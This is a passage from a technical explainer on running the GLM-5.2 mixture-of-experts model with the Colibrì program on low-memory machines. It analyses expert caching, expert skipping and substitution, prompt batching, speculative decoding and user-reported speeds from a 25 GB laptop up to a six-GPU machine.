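Those extra reads are harmless only if the drive would otherwise be idle. The table uses the 2.3 seconds of computation per token measured on the 128 GB desktop and assumes an empty cache. The last column shows the best case, in which reading and computing overlap perfectly.

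| Drive speed | Time per token without guessing | With guessing, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 13.6 s | 14.6 s |
| 3 GB/s | 6.1 s | 4.9 s |
| 7 GB/s | 3.9 s | 2.3 s |
| 12 GB/s | 3.2 s | 2.3 s |

Guessing makes this machine slower if its drive reads less than about 1.4 GB per second, as the July laptop's does, because the drive is already busy nearly all the time. The threshold rises as computation gets faster, since the drive then has less idle time. If computation took the full 0.55 seconds per token that the current version needs with a warm cache, guessing would speed up the machine only with a drive faster than about 6 GB per second.

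A cache changes this calculation because predicted experts that are already in memory don't have to be read. But an expert read by mistake may push out one that a later token needs, which then has to be read again. The program could limit these mistakes by reading only the experts it rates most likely to be needed.

*CCAMoE* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by looking several tokens ahead. Its program first drafts a few tokens using only the experts already in the graphics card's memory, so it doesn't have to wait for others to load. During drafting, the routers still show which experts they would have selected without this restriction. The program fetches some of these in the background, giving less weight to predictions from drafts that left out many of them. It also limits how many it fetches so that the transfers finish in time. The full model then checks the draft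 with its normal routing and discards any tokens that fail the check, which preserves answer quality.

This works well even with few experts in the cache. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the full model accepted an average of 4.75 out of every eight drafted tokens with 31 per cent of the experts cached, and 2.28 with 12.5 per cent. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, CCAMoE was 1.78 to 2.33 times as fast as the best competing system in each test. On an older card with 10 GB of memory, it was 1.20 to 1.34 times as fast.

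The other experts were in main memory, not on a drive, and during the check the processor ran any that were still missing. A 25 GB laptop running GLM-5.2 can hold less than 3 per cent of the experts, far below the smallest share that Zhang and colleagues tested. Drafts from so few experts would probably be poor, and a slow drive could fetch few of the missing experts while the drafts were being written.

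### Running fewer experts, or different ones

Unlike caching and guessing, Colibrì's TOPP setting can change the model's answers, because it skips the experts that would contribute least. When TOPP is set to 0.7, the program apparently goes through the eight chosen experts from the highest weight down and stops once their total weight reaches that value. If the weights were 0.30, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04, it would run the first four, which add up to 0.74, and skip the rest.

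In the test by Sleeping Robots, this cut the number of experts per token from about 576 to 331. Reads from the drive fell from about 187 to 104, and the speed rose from 0.30 to 0.42 tokens per second. The project calls the effect on quality small, and Sleeping Robots found the text coherent. But 24 tokens can reveal only a total breakdown, not how many more questions GLM-5.2 gets wrong with the setting on.

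TurinTech's *GLM 5.2 MaxMin108 GGUF* is an extreme example of what can go wrong when experts are missing. This version of the model permanently keeps only 108 of the 256 experts in each layer and stores its weights in about 2.6 bits each. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 87.3 to 63.0, and according to its page, its factual answers "can be fluent and confidently wrong". TOPP is much milder because every expert remains available to tokens for which it has a high weight. Still, a short, fluent answer is weak evidence that quality has not dropped.

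A program can replace a missing expert with one already in memory instead of skipping it. *BuddyMoE* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses substitutes in advance by counting how often the router picks each pair of experts for the same token, and pairs that are often picked together become "buddies". This is a questionable measure of similarity, since two experts may be picked together because they contribute different things. The program makes no substitution when the router strongly prefers certain experts or when too many of the needed experts are missing.

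Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts per layer, using two sets of science questions. The graphics card's memory held three quarters of the experts.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 73.5% | 34.2 |
| Random substitutes | 55% | 39.7 |
| Up to 16 buddies per expert, no limit on substitutions | 52.5% | 37.1 |
| Up to 16 buddies per expert, at most four substitutions per token | 54% | 38.5 |
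| Up to 16 buddies per expert, at most three substitutions per token | 69.5% | 36.8 |

In the best of these results, the model runs 7 per cent faster but gives 15 per cent more wrong answers, a loss of accuracy that the paper's summary calls negligible. The limit on substitutions seems to provide most of the protection for accuracy, since without it the buddies did slightly worse than random experts. Without a limit, a shorter list of four buddies worked better and reached 64 per cent.

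A gentler approach is to add a bonus to the router's scores for experts already in memory, so that the router favors them when scores are close. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) points out that if the bonus depends on which transfers have finished, the choice of experts depends on timing, so the same prompt could give different answers on different runs. The paper's method avoids this by basing the bonus on a separate record of what the cache should contain.

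Bacon and colleagues measured the effect of restricting the router to cached experts. Every version that was faster than LRU lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, by at least 6.5 per cent on average. With a fixed set of experts chosen based on the first 64 tokens, the reduction was about 10 per cent. Such errors can also build up. Zhang and colleagues note that a wrong expert affects both the KV cache and the text, and that returning to normal routing later doesn't repair either.

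Training could in principle make a model reuse its experts more, but the results so far are mixed. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* cites an experiment by Suram (2026), who trained small models from scratch for this purpose and couldn't reduce cache misses without making their predictions worse. Bacon and colleagues retrained OLMoE's router to get more hits in a simulated cache, but the model then needed 32,050 copies in the real program, up from 31,915.

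By default, Colibrì runs every expert the router chooses, and BuddyMoE's results support that choice for a small laptop. BuddyMoE was tested with at least 37.5 per cent of the experts in fast memory. Colibrì on a small laptop would have less than 3 per cent there, so it would have to substitute most of the eight experts in every layer to save much reading. In the BuddyMoE test, accuracy had already fallen to 54 per cent when the limit on substitutions rose from three to four.

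## Processing several tokens together: prompts, drafts and parallel conversations

On a cold start, Colibrì reads 600 experts to produce one token. When several tokens go through the model in the same pass, it lists all the experts that a layer's router has chosen for them and reads each expert once, so tokens that need the same expert share a read from the drive. Colibrì can share reads this way when it reads a prompt, guesses tokens ahead, or runs several conversations at once.

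### How many experts a group of tokens needs

Suppose that routers spread their choices evenly and that each token chooses independently. A token uses 8 of a layer's 256 experts, so the chance that it skips a particular expert is 1 − 8/256. The chance that all k tokens in a pass skip it is that number to the power of k, which gives:

experts needed per layer = 256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^k)

| Tokens in the pass | Experts per layer | Data read | Data per token |
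|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11.3 GB | 11.3 GB |
| 2 | 15.8 | 22.3 GB | 11.2 GB |
| 4 | 30.5 | 43.3 GB | 10.8 GB |
| 16 | 102 | 145 GB | 9.0 GB |
| 64 | 222 | 315 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 256 | 255.9 | 363 GB | 1.4 GB |
| 1,024 | 256 | 363 GB | 0.35 GB |

At 1 GB per second, the last column also gives the reading time per token in seconds. Small groups of tokens save almost nothing. The saving becomes large only when the pass already needs most of the layer's experts, so further tokens add few new ones.

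Real tokens share more experts than the formula predicts. In *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Lan (2026) recorded which experts four smaller models used for Wikipedia articles. The table compares the formula with Lan's measurements for eight neighbouring tokens.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Needed by 8 tokens, formula | Needed by 8 tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
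| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 52 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 35 | 30 |

If GLM-5.2 falls within the same range, eight neighbouring tokens need between 31 and 49 experts per layer, fewer than the 57 given by the formula.

A program benefits only if it combines the requests. Lan found that llama.cpp and MLX-LM, a program for Macs, handled each token's experts separately in passes of up to eight tokens. Lan changed both to fetch each expert once per pass, but the combined calculation moved data more slowly. As a result, the change sped up only passes of five to eight tokens in some cases, and gave no speedup in others. Those models were in fast memory. When the experts are on a drive, avoiding a 19-millisecond read should easily make up for the slower calculation.

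### Reading a prompt

Before GLM-5.2 can write the first token of an answer, it has to process every token of the prompt and store the attention data in the KV cache. All of the prompt tokens are available from the start, so they can go through each layer together. Colibrì can read an expert, apply it to every prompt token routed to it, and then discard it, so it doesn't need to hold a whole layer in memory.

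A prompt of a few hundred tokens uses nearly every expert, so processing it in one pass requires reading up to 363 GB, which takes about six minutes at 1 GB per second. For a 500-token prompt, that is 0.7 seconds per token. Processing the same tokens one by one would take over an hour and a half.

Short prompts are much less efficient. By the formula, a 20-token question needs 120 experts per layer, or 170 GB in total. The July laptop would spend nearly three minutes reading them, about as long as it needs to generate 15 tokens.

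Measurements in colibrì's documentation show the same effect of length, although they come from different models and machines, all with graphics cards:

| Model | Prompt | Time to process it | Speed compared with generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31 tokens | 46.5 s | 1.9 times |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 240 tokens | 66 to 82 s | 2.2 to 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3,324 tokens | 90 s | about 24 times |

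The program giannisan describes processes prompts at 0.35 tokens per second, slower than the 0.40 at which it generates text. Either it handles prompt tokens one at a time, or the test used a very short prompt with an empty cache.

For long prompts, calculation becomes the limit. At the peak rate JustVugg reported, the arithmetic takes about 0.16 seconds per prompt token, so beyond roughly 2,300 tokens it takes longer than the six minutes of reading. On a slower processor, this happens with shorter prompts. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) tested a server with coding sessions that started with about 80,000 tokens. The July laptop would need at least three and a half hours for a prompt of that length, even without counting attention.

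Keeping the KV cache between turns avoids most of that work. This can fail when a coding agent sends a short request in between, for example to title the conversation, and that request takes over the cache. Colibrì now sets the main conversation's cache aside and restores it afterwards. In a test with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, this cut the time for an agent's 14,810-token second turn from 86 seconds to 4.9.

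Colibrì processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones, so it also has a mode that generates no text. The user supplies a document, a question and a list of allowed answers, and the program calculates the probability of each answer. With Qwen3.6, this mode answered four questions about one document 5.7 times as fast as generating the answers. The saving could be larger on a slow drive. GLM-5.2 could give a yes or no on a 500-token document after one six-minute pass, while a 300-token written answer would take almost an hour more.

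### Guessing tokens ahead

Generated tokens can't share a pass in the same way, because the model needs each one before it can calculate the next. Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing:

1. A small, fast predictor drafts the next few tokens.
2. The full model processes the latest token and the drafts in one pass, which gives its own choice of next token at every position.
3. The program accepts the drafts in order for as long as they match the model's choices.
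4. At the first mismatch, it uses the model's token and discards the remaining drafts. If all the drafts match, the pass yields one extra token from the model.

With three drafts, a pass yields between one and four tokens.

GLM-5.2's predictor is its MTP head, which combines the main model's last list of numbers with the token just chosen and predicts the token after that. Running it again on its own output gives the next guess. Each guess requires only eight experts, or about 0.3 GB at 8 bits per weight, so nearly all the work of drafting is in checking the guesses.

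The check also means that drafting needn't change the answers. If the model always takes its most likely token, every accepted draft is the token it would have written without drafting. If it picks at random according to its probabilities, a standard rule for accepting drafts preserves those probabilities. For example, if the head gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the full model gives it 0.4, the program accepts it 80 per cent of the time. After a rejection, it picks from the tokens to which the head gave a lower probability than the full model does.

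In practice, rounding can cause small differences. mlx-optiq's *MTP and spec decoding on Apple Silicon* describes a program that gave slightly different results when it processed several tokens together than when it processed them one at a time. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one ranks first.

### The four-bit head that didn't work

The first GLM-5.2 files for Colibrì stored the MTP head in 4 bits, and jlnsrk said the head would yield about two tokens per pass. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 容器(约 370 GB)*, a Chinese-language page for a later copy, the full model rejected so many of the 4-bit head's guesses that the head was practically unusable. That copy and the file the project now recommends both have an 8-bit head. JustVugg reports 2.2 to 2.8 tokens per pass with the 8-bit head.

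The 4-bit precision was probably not the main problem. Hugging Face also hosts a 4-bit head with a separate scale for every 32 weights. A version of that head with some experts removed yielded 3.4 to 5.0 tokens per pass on servers and made generation 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast. Colibrì's first head instead had one scale per row, the method that also damaged the main model's answers.

How often the guesses are right depends on the text. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 MTP MLX* reports that a 4-bit head for Macs, guessing three tokens at a time, got 77.9 per cent of its guesses right on C++ code and 46.2 per cent on creative writing. For GLM-5.2 on servers, FriendliAI reports 46 to 52 per cent on natural text. In coding sessions with five guesses at a time, LMSYS often saw five or more tokens per pass, out of a possible six.

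### Why drafting can slow generation

A pass with three drafts has four tokens, which need 30.5 experts per layer by the formula, or about 2,290 in all. If the pass yields 2.67 tokens, that is about 860 expert loads per token, compared with 600 without drafting. Even if 77.9 per cent of the guesses were right, as with the C++ code, each token would still need about 690 loads.

Sleeping Robots measured this on the 128 GB desktop, using the 8-bit head and three drafts. The model accepted 52 per cent of the guesses and each pass yielded 2.67 tokens, but generation slowed. It fell from 0.31 to 0.28 tokens per second with a cold cache and from 0.30 to 0.28 with a warm one.

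The post attributes this to the extra experts, comparing about 914 loads per token with drafting to 331 without. That near-tripling exaggerates the effect of drafting, because the run with 331 loads also skipped low-scoring experts. Skipping apparently did nothing while drafting was on, since the cache hit rate, acceptance and memory use were the same whether or not experts were skipped. The right baseline is therefore the run with neither skipping nor drafting, which made 576 loads per token. Drafting raised that number by about 60 per cent.

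The figure of 914 may be too high. At 2.67 tokens per pass, it comes to around 2,440 loads per pass, slightly more than the 2,400 that four tokens would need if they had no experts in common. Based on Lan's measurements, they probably shared some. The program probably counted a shared expert once for every token that chose it, in which case fewer experts came from the drive than it counted. The 24-token test was also very short, with about nine passes and 27 guesses.

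Lan gives a general condition for drafting to help. If each guess has a probability a of being right once the previous ones were, k guesses speed up generation only when:

extra time for the longer pass < (a + a² + … + a^k) × time for a one-token pass

A dense model uses the same weights however many tokens are in the pass, so guesses add little time and even mediocre ones help. Hugging Face's *mlx mtp graft* describes adding an MTP head to the dense Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac. The model ran 1.39 times as fast with 53 per cent of first guesses accepted on Chinese prose, almost the same rate as on the desktop. For GLM-5.2 with an empty cache and evenly spread routing, three guesses add 2.8 times as much reading as a one-token pass needs, so they would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time to break even.

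Overlap between neighbouring tokens lowers that threshold. A single guess reduces reading per token if its chance of being correct is greater than the share of its experts that the previous token did not use. In Lan's measurements of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a token shared 48 per cent of its experts with the previous one, so a single guess would need to be right more than 52 per cent of the time.

But a cache can save those shared reads without drafting. If the experts used for one token are still in memory when the next token needs them, processing the two together saves no further reads, and a wrong guess still causes extra ones.

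In *SpecFit*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured drafting with and without a cache. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on a server graphics card, with all the experts in main memory and space on the card for 48 of the 128 experts in each layer. A separate draft model, EAGLE-3, supplied seven guesses per pass, some of them alternatives for the same position.

| Task | Cache | Experts copied per token, without drafting | With drafting | Change in speed |
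|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | no | 401 | 487 | 0.90 times |
| Summaries | yes | 50 | 73 | 1.02 times |
| School mathematics | no | 398 | 346 | 1.33 times |
| School mathematics | yes | 77 | 93 | 1.55 times |

Without a cache, drafting reduced copying for mathematics, where each pass yielded 4.35 tokens, but not for summaries, where each pass yielded 2.54. With a cache, drafting increased copying for both. Drafting still made mathematics much faster because it reduces the number of passes, and each pass also spends time on work other than copying. An expert took about 0.4 milliseconds to load on that card. The July laptop needs almost fifty times as long, so extra reads would quickly cancel out any time that drafting saved on other work.

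Cao and colleagues' method, SpecFit, checks only the guesses likely enough to be right to justify using the experts they need. For summaries, it checked an average of 2.9 guesses instead of seven and generated text 21.6 per cent faster than EAGLE-3 with the same cache. However, it used a record prepared in advance that listed the experts each guess would need. A real program would have to predict those experts, although a simulated predictor that was right only 60 per cent of the time gave almost the same speed on mathematics.

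### Where drafting helps Colibrì

The old documentation that Sleeping Robots quotes warned that drafting could slow generation until the cache warmed up. The current documentation reports a case where drafting made generation 32 per cent slower even with about 85 per cent of requests answered from the cache. It doesn't name the hardware, so we can't tell how much of the slowdown came from reading experts and how much from calculation. At that hit rate, though, GLM-5.2 would still read about 90 uncached experts per token without drafting.

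The clearest gains come from smaller models. With Qwen3.6 on a 24 GB graphics card, the MTP head raised the speed from about 102 to 118 tokens per second using Nvidia's CUDA software, and from about 84 to 105 using Vulkan, which works on most brands of card. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, it raised the speed by 16 to 20 per cent without changing the output.

Prompt lookup produces drafts without an MTP head. The program searches the earlier text for the latest few tokens and uses whatever followed them as the draft. This suits code edits, which repeat much of the original, but the gain there was only 6 to 7 per cent.

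Colibrì leaves drafting off for DeepSeek V4, where it takes more time than it saves. For DeepSeek V4.1, the number of guesses depends on the draft model's confidence, and the program skips guesses that are unlikely to save time. For GLM-5.2 on a small laptop, the safest choice is `DRAFT=0`, which turns drafting off.

### Several conversations at once

Colibrì's server can run up to 16 conversations together and generate the next token for each in the same pass. Unlike drafted tokens, these tokens all end up in an answer, so combining them can't increase the amount of data read per token when the cache is empty.

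However, the gain is small. If the model selects experts independently for each of 16 conversations, one pass reads 145 GB. On the July laptop, this takes about 145 seconds and produces 16 tokens, raising total output from 0.09 to 0.11 tokens per second. Each conversation therefore gets a new token about every 145 seconds, compared with every 11 seconds if it ran alone. Conversations on similar topics may share more experts. Very different ones will compete for space in the expert cache, which can cancel some of the gain on a machine with more memory.

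Each conversation also needs its own KV cache. The caches for sixteen conversations of 4,096 tokens each take up 11.9 GB in 32-bit form, more than the 10.7 GB that the 25 GB machine has for KV and expert caches together. In 16-bit form they take up 6 GB, leaving room for only about three experts per layer.

In the discussion under vforno's announcement, zozbot234 suggested that even a very slow pass could be useful if it served a large enough batch, but noted that this would require very small KV caches. According to the formula, cutting the reading per token to a tenth would take about 320 simultaneous conversations. At 4,096 tokens each, their 16-bit KV caches alone would fill 119 GB.

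## Measured speed, from a laptop to a six-GPU machine

Users have reported that Colibrì runs GLM-5.2 at speeds from 0.02 to 9.2 tokens per second. The slowest machine is an old workstation with 20 GB of memory, and the fastest has six Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards.

JustVugg lists the original laptop, the RTX 5070 Ti machine, the six-card machine and the fastest Strix Halo result. Strix Halo is AMD's code name for the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip whose processor and graphics unit share up to 128 GB of memory. The owners of the Threadripper and the Dell server, efficax and egberts1, posted their results under vforno's *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer*. The M5 Max result and the 0.40 figure for a Strix Halo machine come from the project's July documentation, as quoted in Pinggy's *Self hosting a 744B param LLM with only 25 GB RAM* (2026). A dash means the source doesn't give that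 detail.

| Machine | Memory | Drive | Graphics card | Settings | Cache | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Xeon workstation | 20 GB | NVMe | not used | six combinations | 3% hits | 0.02 |
| Original laptop | 25 GB | 1 GB/s | not used | – | cold | 0.05–0.1 |
| Dell PowerEdge T710 server | 192 GB | – | – | – | – | 0.091 |
| Strix Halo | 128 GB | 3.3 GB/s | not used | 8-bit MTP head, learned pins | – | 0.40 |
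| Strix Halo | 128 GB | 3.0 GB/s | not used | TOPP 0.7, no drafting | warm | 0.42 |
| Threadripper, 32 cores | 128 GB | 7 GB/s | not used | TOPP 0.7 | cold | 0.44 |
| Apple M5 Max | 128 GB | 4 GB/s | not used | default | – | 1.06 |
| RTX 5070 Ti machine | – | – | RTX 5070 Ti | – | – | 1.07 |
| Strix Halo | 128 GB | up to 7 GB/s | not used | TOPP 0.7, DIRECT, PIPE, learned pins | warm | 1.10 |
| Strix Halo | 128 GB | – | not used | – | warm | 1.83 |
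| Six RTX 5090s | – | not needed for experts | 6 × 32 GB | all experts in memory | – | 5.8–6.8, later 9.0–9.2 |

Each owner chose the prompt, the settings and the version of the program, so small differences between rows mean little. At least three of the runs used TOPP 0.7, which skips low-scoring experts and so changes the model's calculations. The 0.42 figure comes from a 24-token answer, and most owners don't say how long their answers were. People may also be more likely to post good results than disappointing ones. None of this could explain the wide gap between the laptop and the six-card machine.

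The July results probably also come from the first 4-bit files, which the project no longer recommends. The newer files have larger experts, and the program couldn't use its fast integer routines on them until version 1.7.0 in August. In that release, JustVugg added this as an option and made the routines 1.45 to 2.65 times as fast. Someone who installs Colibrì today could therefore see a lower or higher speed than the table shows for the same machine.

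Pinggy's widely visible figure of 2 to 4 tokens per second for the 25 GB laptop with a warm cache is almost certainly too high. At that speed, a drive that delivers 1 GB per second could supply at most 0.25 to 0.5 GB per token, or 13 to 26 of the 600 experts each token needs. At least 96 per cent of the experts needed would therefore have to be in the cache already, though it holds less than 3 per cent of the model's experts.

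### What little memory and old processors do

tsp ran the most carefully repeated test on the slowest machine, the 20 GB workstation, asking why the sky is blue ten times with each of six combinations of settings. Colibrì used about 14 GB of memory. After the resident weights and buffers, that left room for fewer than two experts per layer, so the cache served only 3 per cent of requests.

All six combinations have a listed speed of 0.02 tokens per second after rounding, but using two loader threads to read experts in the background cut the time for the answer from about 1,850 seconds to about 1,550. Bypassing the operating system's page cache and guessing the next layer's experts made almost no further difference.

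The speed and the times are inconsistent, though. At 0.02 tokens per second, the program would generate only 31 to 38 tokens in 1,550 to 1,895 seconds, too few for the three short paragraphs requested in the prompt. Either the program cut the answer off after a sentence or two, or the true speed was higher.

The Dell server had nearly ten times as much memory, enough to hold almost half of all the experts, but generated only 0.091 tokens per second. Its two Xeon processors date from around 2011 and lack AVX2, a set of instructions that lets newer processors do many small calculations at once. Slow calculation is the most likely reason for the low speed, although egberts1 didn't describe the drive or say whether the cache had filled.

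### The Strix Halo experiment

Sleeping Robots ran version 1.0 on a Strix Halo desktop, with the model stored on a second drive that read about 3 GB per second. The test varied TOPP (off or 0.7) and drafting (off or three guessed tokens per pass).

The program ran twice for each of the four combinations, once cold and once warm. Each run had a memory limit of 100 GB, started from the same 18-token prompt and generated 24 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Between combinations, the tester deleted the record of which experts past runs had used.

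| TOPP | Drafting | Cold, tok/s | Warm, tok/s | Cache hit rate | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0.28 | 0.28 | 59.6% | 89.3 GB |
| off | off | 0.31 | 0.30 | 67.6% | 85.7 GB |
| 0.7 | on | 0.29 | 0.29 | 59.6% | 89.3 GB |
| 0.7 | off | 0.40 | 0.42 | 68.7% | 85.9 GB |

TOPP made the largest difference, raising warm speed by 40 per cent with drafting off. Drafting slowed generation because it needed extra experts.

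The project's documentation had predicted 0.5 to 1 token per second for a drive of this class. Sleeping Robots calls the results consistent with that, but even the fastest of the eight was below 0.5. efficax, whose drive was more than twice as fast, also complained that the Threadripper ran much slower than the documentation estimated.

The runs were too short to show how much a warm cache helps. In the fastest run, the program read roughly 2,500 experts from the drive. The cache had room for 4,200, so the run ended before those reads could have replaced its contents even once.

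A longer test on another machine showed more improvement. Tabbit's *r/LocalLLaMA Field Test* (2026) summarises a Reddit post about a computer with 132 GB of memory, though Tabbit couldn't recheck the original. The first token came at 0.03 tokens per second, with a hit rate of 21 per cent. The speed reached 0.15 after several short prompts and 0.22 after more use, when the hit rate was 71 per cent. The speed rose sevenfold while the number of experts read per token fell by less than two thirds, so the first token probably also included some one-time startup work.

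Timings for the fastest Strix Halo run divide its 57 seconds as follows:

| Work | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert calculations | 26.8 s | 47% |
| Waiting for the drive | 22.7 s | 40% |
| Attention | 3.8 s | 7% |
| Everything else | 3.4 s | 6% |

Upgrading only the drive or only the processor would not have made this machine fast. If the drive had delivered every expert instantly, the remaining 34 seconds of work would still have limited the speed to 0.71 tokens per second. If the calculations had taken no time, waiting for the drive would have limited it to about 1.06.

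### Why the same chip ran at 1.10 and 1.83

Another Strix Halo owner reported a sustained 1.10 tokens per second, 2.6 times the best result in the experiment. Sleeping Robots gives three reasons for the difference. The other machine had a faster drive, an SK hynix P41 that probably delivers 5 to 6 GB per second for Colibrì's scattered reads. The machine's cache had also warmed up for longer. Finally, it used the DIRECT and PIPE settings, which bypass the page cache and overlap reading with calculation.

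These reasons can't be the whole explanation if they affect only the waiting time. At 1.10 tokens per second, a token takes 0.91 seconds, but calculation alone took 1.42 seconds per token in the experiment. The other machine must also have calculated at least a third faster.

Two things could have slowed the calculations in the experiment, though neither explanation has been tested. Without DIRECT, the system's extra copying competes with the calculations for access to memory. The program may also have used too many threads. Its setup script counted 32 cores, but the chip has 16 physical cores that each run two threads. On the Threadripper, efficax got the best speed only by restricting the program to one thread per physical core.

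The evidence for the drive's role is somewhat better. The Strix Halo machine in the July documentation had a drive almost as slow as the one in the experiment, and it generated text at almost the same speed, 0.40 tokens per second.

The 1.83 figure is harder to interpret because JustVugg lists only the chip, its memory and a warm cache. The report is number 200 in the project's tracker, and the August changes that sped up the calculations are numbered above 1,070, so the report was opened before them. If the measurement is as old as the report, a current version might be faster.

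Memory settings also affect speed on Apple machines. According to Tabbit, the M5 Max ran at 1.06 tokens per second while Colibrì itself used only 21.8 GB of the 128 GB. A commenter on vforno's announcement noted a hit rate of 23 per cent. Reading all the missing experts at 4 GB per second would take 2.2 seconds per token, more than twice the measured time, so macOS must have supplied many of them from its page cache. With a 96 GB limit and the GPU turned on, the speed rose to 1.83 tokens per second, and with a 110 GB limit it reached about 2.06.

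### How Colibrì uses a graphics card

A graphics card can hold the weights that every token uses, and it can hold some of the experts. At startup, Colibrì fills the card's free memory with the experts that past conversations needed most, and it adjusts the selection during a chat. Each layer then works like this:

1. The card computes attention and the shared expert, if their weights fit on it.
2. The router picks the experts.
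3. The card runs those it holds. At the same time, the processor runs the others, which come from main memory or the drive.
4. The program adds up the results.

Running each expert where it is stored avoids a lot of copying. To use an expert on the card, the program sends the token's list of 6,144 numbers, about 25 KB, and gets back a list of the same size, instead of copying the 19 MB expert.

The gain is large when most of the experts fit in the graphics cards' memory. JustVugg reports that Qwen3.6 went from 1.44 to 10.05 tokens per second on two 8 GB cards and produced the same 200-token answer as on the processor. That test began without a record of past use. With one, the model later reached 11.3 tokens per second on two 8 GB cards.

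GLM-5.2 is a much harder case. A 16 GB card could hold about 850 of its experts, just over 4 per cent, or only around 300 if it also held the resident weights. The RTX 5070 Ti has at most 16 GB, so much of that machine's speed of 1.07 tokens per second probably comes from a fast drive or plenty of main memory. The Strix Halo desktop in the experiment also had an RTX 4070 Super, which Sleeping Robots left unused. The card had only 1.76 GB free for experts, enough for 93 of them, or half a per cent of the total.

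The six RTX 5090s can't hold the whole model, because together they have 192 GB of memory and the experts take up more than 360 GB. "Every expert resident" must therefore mean that about half the experts are on the cards and the rest are in main memory, where the processor runs them.

This would explain why a change to main memory made a six-GPU machine so much faster. A server with several processors has a separate bank of memory attached to each, and a processor reads its own bank faster than the other banks. If most of the experts end up in one bank, the processors have to wait for access to it. JustVugg reports that spreading some of the weights across the banks raised the speed from 5.8–6.8 to 9.0–9.2 tokens per second.

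An integrated graphics unit has no fast memory of its own, and reads the same main memory as the processor. It can still help by doing calculations, and by keeping experts in memory that would otherwise come from the drive. JustVugg measured the effect on an eight-core AMD desktop with a Radeon 780M:

| Test | Processor only | Experts on the graphics unit | Experts and other layers on it |
|---|---|---|---|
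| Qwen3.6, generation | 6.0 tok/s | 8.0 tok/s | 9.9 tok/s |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, generation | 3.5 tok/s | 3.8 tok/s | 3.2 tok/s |
| OLMoE, generation | 23.1 tok/s | 12.8 tok/s | 17.3 tok/s |
| Qwen3.6, time to read 512 prompt tokens | 35.7 s | 12.2 s | 9.5 s |

Reading a prompt sped up the most, because the graphics unit can apply each weight it fetches to many tokens. OLMoE became slower. All its experts already fit in main memory, so the graphics unit saved no reads and added the work of coordinating with the processor. On a laptop with Intel's Iris Xe graphics, Qwen3.6 also slowed, from 2.1 tokens per second to between 1.7 and 1.9. Colibrì's setup program therefore turns on integrated graphics for only three models.

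### Other models in late 2026

Most of the models Colibrì now runs are faster than GLM-5.2, and some generate text on an ordinary computer as fast as a person reads. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* puts reading speed at 5 to 10 tokens per second. The low end of that range roughly matches a reading speed of 240 words a minute, which is about 5 tokens per second.

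On the AMD desktop, Qwen3.6 exceeds the lower end of that range using only the processor. An Intel i5-13500 desktop runs a 2-bit version of Inkling-2-Mini, a 9 GB download, at 8.4 tokens per second without using its graphics card, and Flint, a 40-billion-parameter model, at 15.8. Older or thinner laptops may be slower, like the Iris Xe machine, which ran at 2.1 tokens per second.

Results from the same Intel desktop best show what happens as models grow, because JustVugg ran many models on it. It has 62 GB of main memory, a 24 GB Nvidia card and two solid-state drives. All the models except the first are heavily compressed.

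| Model | File size | Tokens per second with the card |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-2-Mini, 4-bit | 18 GB | 41 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84 GB | 41.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 95 GB | 5.2–5.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 106 GB | 7.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | 176 GB | 1.55–1.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 202 GB | 0.63–0.66 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 233 GB | 1.34–1.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 594 GB | 0.35 |

The card and main memory together hold at most 86 GB. Models well above that size are much slower because the machine has to read the rest from its drives. A 195 GB version of GLM-5.3-Flash took about 20 seconds per token on a machine with 25 GB of memory, a warm cache and an ordinary disk, over a hundred times as long as the 95 GB version takes here.

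Speed depends on more than file size. Mistral-Large-4 is larger than GLM-5.2 and uses more parameters per token, yet it runs twice as fast. Perhaps more of its weights are used for every token and so stay in memory, but the documentation doesn't explain the difference.

The GLM-5.2 file in this table is the "1-bit" version. The desktop ran it at about 0.65 tokens per second, at least six times the July laptop's speed, but the desktop has about two and a half times as much memory, a graphics card and a second drive. The compression also reduces accuracy. The two Strix Halo machines that passed 1 token per second used 4-bit weights and had no separate graphics card.

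The full 1.56 TB version of Kimi K3 takes about 9.4 seconds per token, even on a machine that reads experts about six times as fast as the July laptop. That is roughly the laptop's best speed with GLM-5.2, a model about a quarter of the size. The compressed version of Kimi K3 in the table takes 2.9 seconds per token.

### How long an answer takes

At the original laptop's speed, an answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, takes 1.4 to 2.8 hours. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning first adds another 28 to 56 hours. The table leaves out the time the model takes to read the prompt.

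| Speed | Example | 500-token answer | 10,000 tokens of reasoning | Tokens in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 tok/s | original laptop, low end | 2.8 hours | 56 hours | 1,440 |
| 0.1 tok/s | original laptop, high end | 1.4 hours | 28 hours | 2,880 |
| 0.42 tok/s | Strix Halo experiment | 20 minutes | 6.6 hours | 12,100 |
| 1 tok/s | roughly the M5 Max | 8 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28,800 |
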